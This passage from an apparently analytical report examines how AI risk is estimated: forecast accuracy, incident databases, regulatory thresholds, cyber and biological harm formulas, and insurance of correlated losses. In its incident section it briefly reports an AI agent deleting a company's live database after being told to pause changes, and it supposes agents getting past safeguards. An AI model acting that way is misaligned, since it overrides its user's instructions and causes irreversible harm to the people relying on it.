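Checking all nine scenarios together would be a better test. The ranges are for average yearly losses, so random variation between years would have to be added first. If each 90% range is then sound and the results are independent, about eight of the nine losses should fall inside their ranges. The chance of five or fewer doing so is below 1%, so a result that low would suggest that the ranges are too narrow. Some scenarios will be hard to score because the losses are unlikely to be made public, as when an arms manufacturer discovers a foreign spy.

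Researchers could also check the direction of the changes. The models predicted the largest increase for phishing by amateurs and a fall for ransomware against large companies. A fall in these ransomware attacks would be stronger evidence for the models than another rise in cybercrime, which almost everyone expects. But these predictions compare the world with AI to a world without it, so they depend on the same baseline, which is getting harder to observe.

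### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Forecasts of what AI can do are much easier to score. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts answered short-term questions as well as questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute scored many of the short-term forecasts in a follow-up published in 2025. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy on the short-term questions had little correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

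Comparing forecasters' short-term accuracy does not settle the argument about extinction, because the scores give no strong reason to side with either those who are worried about it or those who are not.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress, although readers had complained that his 2025 forecasts repeated company hype. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September.

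Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Still, most of the errors in these records were underestimates of AI, which is a good reason to distrust a risk estimate that assumes slow progress.

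Forecasters of biological risk underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, but they overestimated how much AI would help novices. The first error is therefore a poor reason to scale up every estimate of harm. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a capability at a third of its true value and the harm it would do at three times its true value. The two errors cancel, so the estimate of expected harm is right by luck, and correcting only the first error would make it three times too high.

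Forecasters also get very little feedback on rare harms. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 3%. If the chance stayed constant, it would take about 84 years without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the first forecaster by ten to one, and the AI in use would have changed greatly long before then.

### What incident databases record

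A count of actual harms would be useful even if it left out the rarest ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives the monitor's totals as about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with around 6,900 records, 50% more than in 2025.

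The conference's report uses these figures to argue that AI risks are turning into recurring harms. But according to a footnote, software sorts the media reports automatically, and changes in coverage or in the collection method can alter the totals, so growth in records is not the same as growth in incidents. This caveat deserves more weight than the argument it qualifies, because records can grow much faster than incidents. If real incidents rose by 25% and journalists became twice as likely to report each one, the records would rise by 150%.

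The totals also don't account for how much AI is used. Nuclear researchers divide accidents by reactor-years, but nobody divides these records by the number of AI users or the number of tasks AI performs. If use doubled while incidents rose 50%, AI would have become safer per use. The monitor's total doesn't measure the size of the risk either, because the monitor counts hazards as well as harms and gives a fake video and a major cyberattack one record each.

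It can be hard to establish whether AI caused an incident, even when everyone agrees about what happened. The cause was clear in July 2025, when an AI agent deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes, but AI's part in most cyberattacks is less obvious. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software flaws do not record AI's part in an attack, even where other sources confirm it. Companies may publicise successes but not failures, and sources can give very different figures for the damage.

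Slow harms may never be reported as incidents. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The study could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. A journalist could not tell from any single dismissal that AI had caused it, yet the combined job losses could be a larger harm than thousands of reported incidents.

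Incident records are more useful for finding gaps in risk models than for estimating totals. A single well-documented attack that follows no path in a model shows that the model is incomplete, however biased the database may be. Records of near misses could also help estimate how often to expect serious AI accidents, as they did for nuclear accidents. Suppose that AI agents got past a safeguard 42 times in one year, and that 40 of these events each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a serious accident while the other two each had a 1-in-20 chance. The expected number of serious accidents that year would be 0.14, even if none happened. Experts would still have to judge the chances, but they would be doing so for events that had actually occurred.

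This would require companies to report embarrassing failures that hurt nobody. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Workshop participants suggested that an independent body collect these reports. They cited the system NASA runs for American aviation, which began because airlines hesitated to give such information directly to their regulator.

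## What decisions the estimates can support

An estimate that nobody can fully check may still be good enough for some decisions. In the invented ransomware example, the modeled yearly loss with AI was $41.6 million, but the true number of attackers could be ten times what the analyst assumed.

| Decision | Using the estimate | With ten times as many attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Which saves more: backups that halve the harm per attack, or filters that stop a fifth of successful attacks? | Backups ($20.8 million against $8.3 million) | Backups ($208 million against $83 million) |
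| Is the yearly loss below a limit of $50 million? | Yes | No ($416 million) |
| How much must insurers charge in total to cover the loss? | $41.6 million | $416 million |

The analyst ranks the two safeguards correctly despite a tenfold error. Correcting the same error pushes the estimate over the limit, but only because it was already close. An estimate of $2 million would have stayed under the limit even after being multiplied by ten. Pricing requires the most accurate estimates, because an insurer loses money on any serious underestimate.

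Rankings can still be wrong if an error affects one option more than another. Backups do little against a gang that steals files without locking them, so a model built on the assumption that every gang locks files will overrate backups. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top option is worth buying. At $30 million a year, the backups are a bad purchase under the estimates in the first column and a very good one under those in the second.

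Because incomplete models tend to underestimate the total, Jackson and colleagues suggest that limits may call for upper-bound estimates. Suppose the limit is $50 million and a model gives sound figures for half of the known attack routes. If its estimate is $60 million, the limit has been broken, but if its estimate is $30 million, the answer is unclear because the missing routes could add more than $20 million.

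### Numerical limits in other industries

Engineers can check whether an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours by calculating from the failure rates of parts they can test. Flying a single aircraft for that long, at ten hours a day, would take about 270,000 years. If an aircraft has three independent systems for the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A manufacturer can measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 on a test bench, but independence is harder to establish, so designers keep such systems physically separate.

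American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one a century for a fleet of 100 reactors. Core damage occurs several steps before anyone outside the plant is hurt, so engineers can estimate its likelihood by analysing pumps, valves and operator errors, without having to predict the wind direction or how quickly a town would evacuate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that American regulators use their nuclear safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety measures. The benchmark therefore affects general rules more than decisions about individual plants.

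Neither industry relies on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields and found that all of them combine estimates with fixed tests. An airliner must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. A reactor must survive a burst coolant pipe even if the most important safety system fails at the same time. The US Navy doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certifying that a submarine's hull is watertight, because nobody can verify them. It requires measurements and test records instead. Submarine engineers do use probabilities for new technology that has no such records, for example to estimate the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries.

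Regulators can enforce these limits largely because they can refuse a licence before anyone uses the product, and because the design then changes little for decades. Inspectors can examine the parts, and engineers use operators' failure reports to correct the estimates. AI systems don't have a stable design or parts that inspectors can examine.

Touzet and colleagues want AI to have fixed tests as well, and argue that the probability of the gravest harms must be zero. They accept that nobody can currently prove this for AI, and call for research into systems whose safety developers could verify. But the industries they cite don't achieve zero either. A reactor can pass every fixed test and still melt down in an accident the tests didn't cover. Fixed tests are a good way to achieve the more modest aim of guaranteeing a minimum standard.

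### What AI rules now require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring estimates of risk. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to do the following before releasing such a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for each.
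2. Analyse each risk, by gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling how harm could come about and estimating the risk.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The company also keeps watching for problems after release and reports its assessment to the EU's AI Office.

Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may use words or a matrix instead of numbers. For the third step, they normally define risk tiers based on what a model can do, and decide in advance which safeguards each tier needs. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

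The Code calls for risk modelling but bases the decision on tiers. A company could estimate an expected loss of $40 million or $4 billion and apply the same safeguards, because its tier depends on capability. The company also writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues add that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on which methods qualify.

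The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists demanding access to models and recalling them among the Commission's enforcement powers.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law does not specify how likely such an incident has to be, so one developer could treat a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 as material and another could ignore it. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law sets no maximum level of risk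 for all of them.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act currently requires an AI developer to state a numerical probability of catastrophe or to keep that probability below a limit. The closest requirement is the AI Act's rule on testing high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds", which does not apply yet and concerns how well a system performs.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

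Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk estimates without relying on them too heavily. They suggest first setting a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals will use AI to cause a given amount of damage. Analysts then model the routes to that harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk above the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back below. Those capabilities become the capability threshold, and the company bases its everyday decisions on tests for them.

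Suppose a government decides that AI may add no more than $20 million to yearly ransomware losses. Analysts estimate the added loss for models with different scores on a hacking benchmark (all figures are invented):

| Benchmark score | Added loss without safeguards | Added loss if safeguards keep out three quarters of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 million | $1 million |
| 40% | $12 million | $3 million |
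| 60% | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| 80% | $70 million | $17.5 million |
| 100% | $150 million | $37.5 million |

A model that scores 60% needs the safeguards, and one that scores 100% needs stronger ones. If all the estimates are three times too low, the added loss at 40% is actually $36 million, and the safeguards should have started one row earlier. A cautious government could allow for this by requiring them at 40% from the start. A threefold error in the risk therefore moves the threshold by one step on the capability scale, which is much easier to tolerate than a threefold error in an insurance premium.

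Koessler and colleagues see advantages in starting from risk. A company that sets its capability thresholds separately might tolerate far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Risk thresholds can use the same units for both. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a product to sell, that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues add that developers have mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to disaster, not how likely it is to do so. This can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

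Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not settle them, because the estimates are so unreliable. Crossing a threshold could oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests, without necessarily blocking a release. Whoever sets a threshold must decide how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits of AI. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do this, but they also encourage companies to experiment with thresholds.

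The link between capability and risk will also change over time. If twice as many criminals take up ransomware next year, a model with the same benchmark score will add more harm than before. Analysts would have to revise the capability thresholds regularly even if the risk threshold never changed.

### One scale for cyber and biological harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, tries to work out such thresholds for the whole industry. Its formula for the expected yearly harm from each type of attack is a shorter version of SaferAI's, with attackers and attempts merged into one number:

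E[H] = N × P × h

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that each succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. Analysts add up the uplift from AI across all types of attack and multiply the total by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public service, higher if anyone can download it, and lower if access is restricted.

The worked case is a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Three of its ten types of attack account for most of the harm:

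| Attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |

All ten add up to $67.9 billion a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a figure borrowed from SB 53, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it is with public access. The estimates for different kinds of release are:

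| Release | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Company's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Most of these inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses. They chose the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm for each type of attack so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, an external estimate of the world's yearly cybercrime losses. That estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% chance of success comes from a test on a simulated network, where Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six runs out of ten. Multiplying separate estimates for each step of such an attack gives 8.4%, and the researchers do not resolve this sevenfold gap.

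The calculation also counts only the extra attempts. If the success rate of the 50,000 existing ransomware attacks on large companies rose from 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion, nearly tripling the $12 billion in the table.

Despite these problems, the researchers are most confident that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, because this holds across the whole range of baselines. It holds mainly because $1 billion is such a small part of the total. With a baseline of $500 billion, any model that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% would exceed it. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion. Every recent model exceeds the threshold, so it can't be used to identify which of them need stronger safeguards. SB 53's $1 billion figure also applies to a single incident, whereas the researchers acknowledge that most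 of the $67.9 billion comes from a very large number of small frauds.

They therefore don't use the dollar figure as the trigger. They propose, as a minimum standard, that a company must add safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all, using a fixed amount of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in two runs out of ten. To avoid acting on a fluke, they would require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition, so the rule does not guard against flukes. The number of runs matters more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs, and a 92% chance in fifty.

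For biological weapons, the paper uses the same formula but measures harm in casualties. It gives no total because the data are missing. The researchers connect casualties to dollars through SB 53, which treats 50 deaths and $1 billion as alternatives. Taken literally, that values a death at $20 million. Righetti's rate implies about $8.3 million, so a combined total would depend heavily on which rate an analyst used.

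On a cautious reading of expert estimates, the biological standard would apply if AI at least doubled an attacker's chance of success. The researchers want to count only help with the hardest stages, such as producing and spreading the agent, because they say better planning leaves the overall chance unchanged. But under their own formula, if an attacker has a 40% chance of making a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out, doubling either figure raises the overall chance from 0.4% to 0.8%. The hard stages matter because they have much more room to improve. In this example, the chance of making a sound plan can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most, while the chance of carrying it out could rise by a factor of 100.

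All of this concerns the risk from a model before its release. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continuously while a system is running. They divide it between the system's data (D), hardware (H) and model (M), and give each a budget:

R(D) + R(H) + R(M) ≤ B(D) + B(H) + B(M)

Software would infer the three risks from the system's behaviour and restrict whichever part seemed to be causing problems. Because the rule compares totals, a risky model could use budget that safe hardware left unused. Banerjee and Raju prove that the system stays within budget under stated assumptions, but someone still has to decide how to measure harm and how large the budgets should be, which are the questions that make risk thresholds hard to set.

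### Insurers and correlated claims

Insurers must either price a risk or refuse to cover it, and in 2026 they are doing both with AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform badly. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that adds one to a general liability policy no longer pays for certain harms that such AI causes.

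The main difficulty for insurers is that many clients may use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, so it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million in a year. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which would probably bankrupt it.

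Real claims would come from both clients' own mistakes and shared flaws. Suppose each client has a 0.8% chance of a claim from its own mistakes, and there is a 0.2% chance of a flaw that hits everyone. Banks often measure risk by value-at-risk, the loss they will not exceed in, say, 99% of years. Here it is about $101 million. That looks safe because it leaves out the shared flaw, which occurs in only one year in 500. Touzet and colleagues describe a better measure for such cases, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Here it is about $2.1 billion.

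Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate hurricane losses that hit many clients at once. These models simulate thousands of possible years of storms, estimate the damage to each insured building, and apply the terms of each policy. An AI version would simulate flaws in widely used AI models, then estimate which clients depend on each model and how much damage they would suffer before switching it off. An insurer could learn about its clients' dependence and likely damage by asking them, but it has no record of AI flaws comparable to the century of weather records available for hurricanes.

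Insurers already face a version of this problem with cyberattacks, and have pushed for estimates in money. Touzet and colleagues describe one leading method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which breaks a company's cyber risk into factors and uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate its yearly loss. Analysts often assume that the factors are independent and that enormous losses are very rare. These assumptions simplify the calculation but can cause analysts to overlook events that would bankrupt an insurer.

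An insurer can limit its exposure without knowing the probability. It could cap its total payment for any one flaw at $500 million, or stop taking new clients who use a model that too many of its existing clients rely on. Excluding the risk limits exposure the most, but it leaves the loss with the client or the people harmed. An exclusion is also poor evidence that the risk is high, since an insurer may exclude a small risk because it can't tell how small it is.

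### Who should make the estimates

An AI developer knows the most about its model and also gains the most from a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could make the incentive to underestimate risk stronger. A high estimate is embarrassing when companies only publish it, but it could cost them billions if exceeding a threshold prevents them from selling a product.

If a developer halves every risk estimate, the ranking of its safeguards stays the same, so its model may still be useful for deciding what to fix first. But the model would be much less trustworthy as proof that the company's risk is below a limit.

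Requiring several models does not solve the problem if the developer chooses them, so someone else has to decide which models count. Suppose three defensible models give yearly losses of $30 million, $60 million and $120 million, and the limit is $50 million. The developer would like to submit only the first. If the regulator insists on the average, $70 million, the developer can add two more models that each give $20 million, which lowers the average to $50 million.

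Touzet and colleagues outline a division of work in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also thought developers should pay for and produce at least the basic models, with outsiders free to challenge or extend them. The participants warned that no organisation should advise a developer and later audit it. An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract has a similar conflict of interest, and one suggestion in the paper is to assign auditors at random.

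Outsiders can check a model only if they can see it, but publishing every detail might help attackers. A good model of a biological attack shows which steps are hardest and what would make them easier. The workshop participants favoured sharing the general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for companies that report a danger before they have a fix, because a company that expects to be sued has a good reason not to look for dangers.

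Groups that are independent of AI developers aren't necessarily neutral. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* builds on a method from SaferAI, which also leads the risk modelling in a consortium working on biological and chemical threats under the AI Act. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it makes it more important for people with no stake in the method to test it.

Some workshop participants liked the idea of an international body that would compare independently built models, as the IPCC does for the climate, but they also saw drawbacks. Governments that prefer low estimates have put pressure on the IPCC, which works by consensus, and AI companies and their host countries would have similar reasons to press for low figures. A smaller group of specialists might resist that pressure better, but would find it harder to win public trust or get the information it needed from developers.
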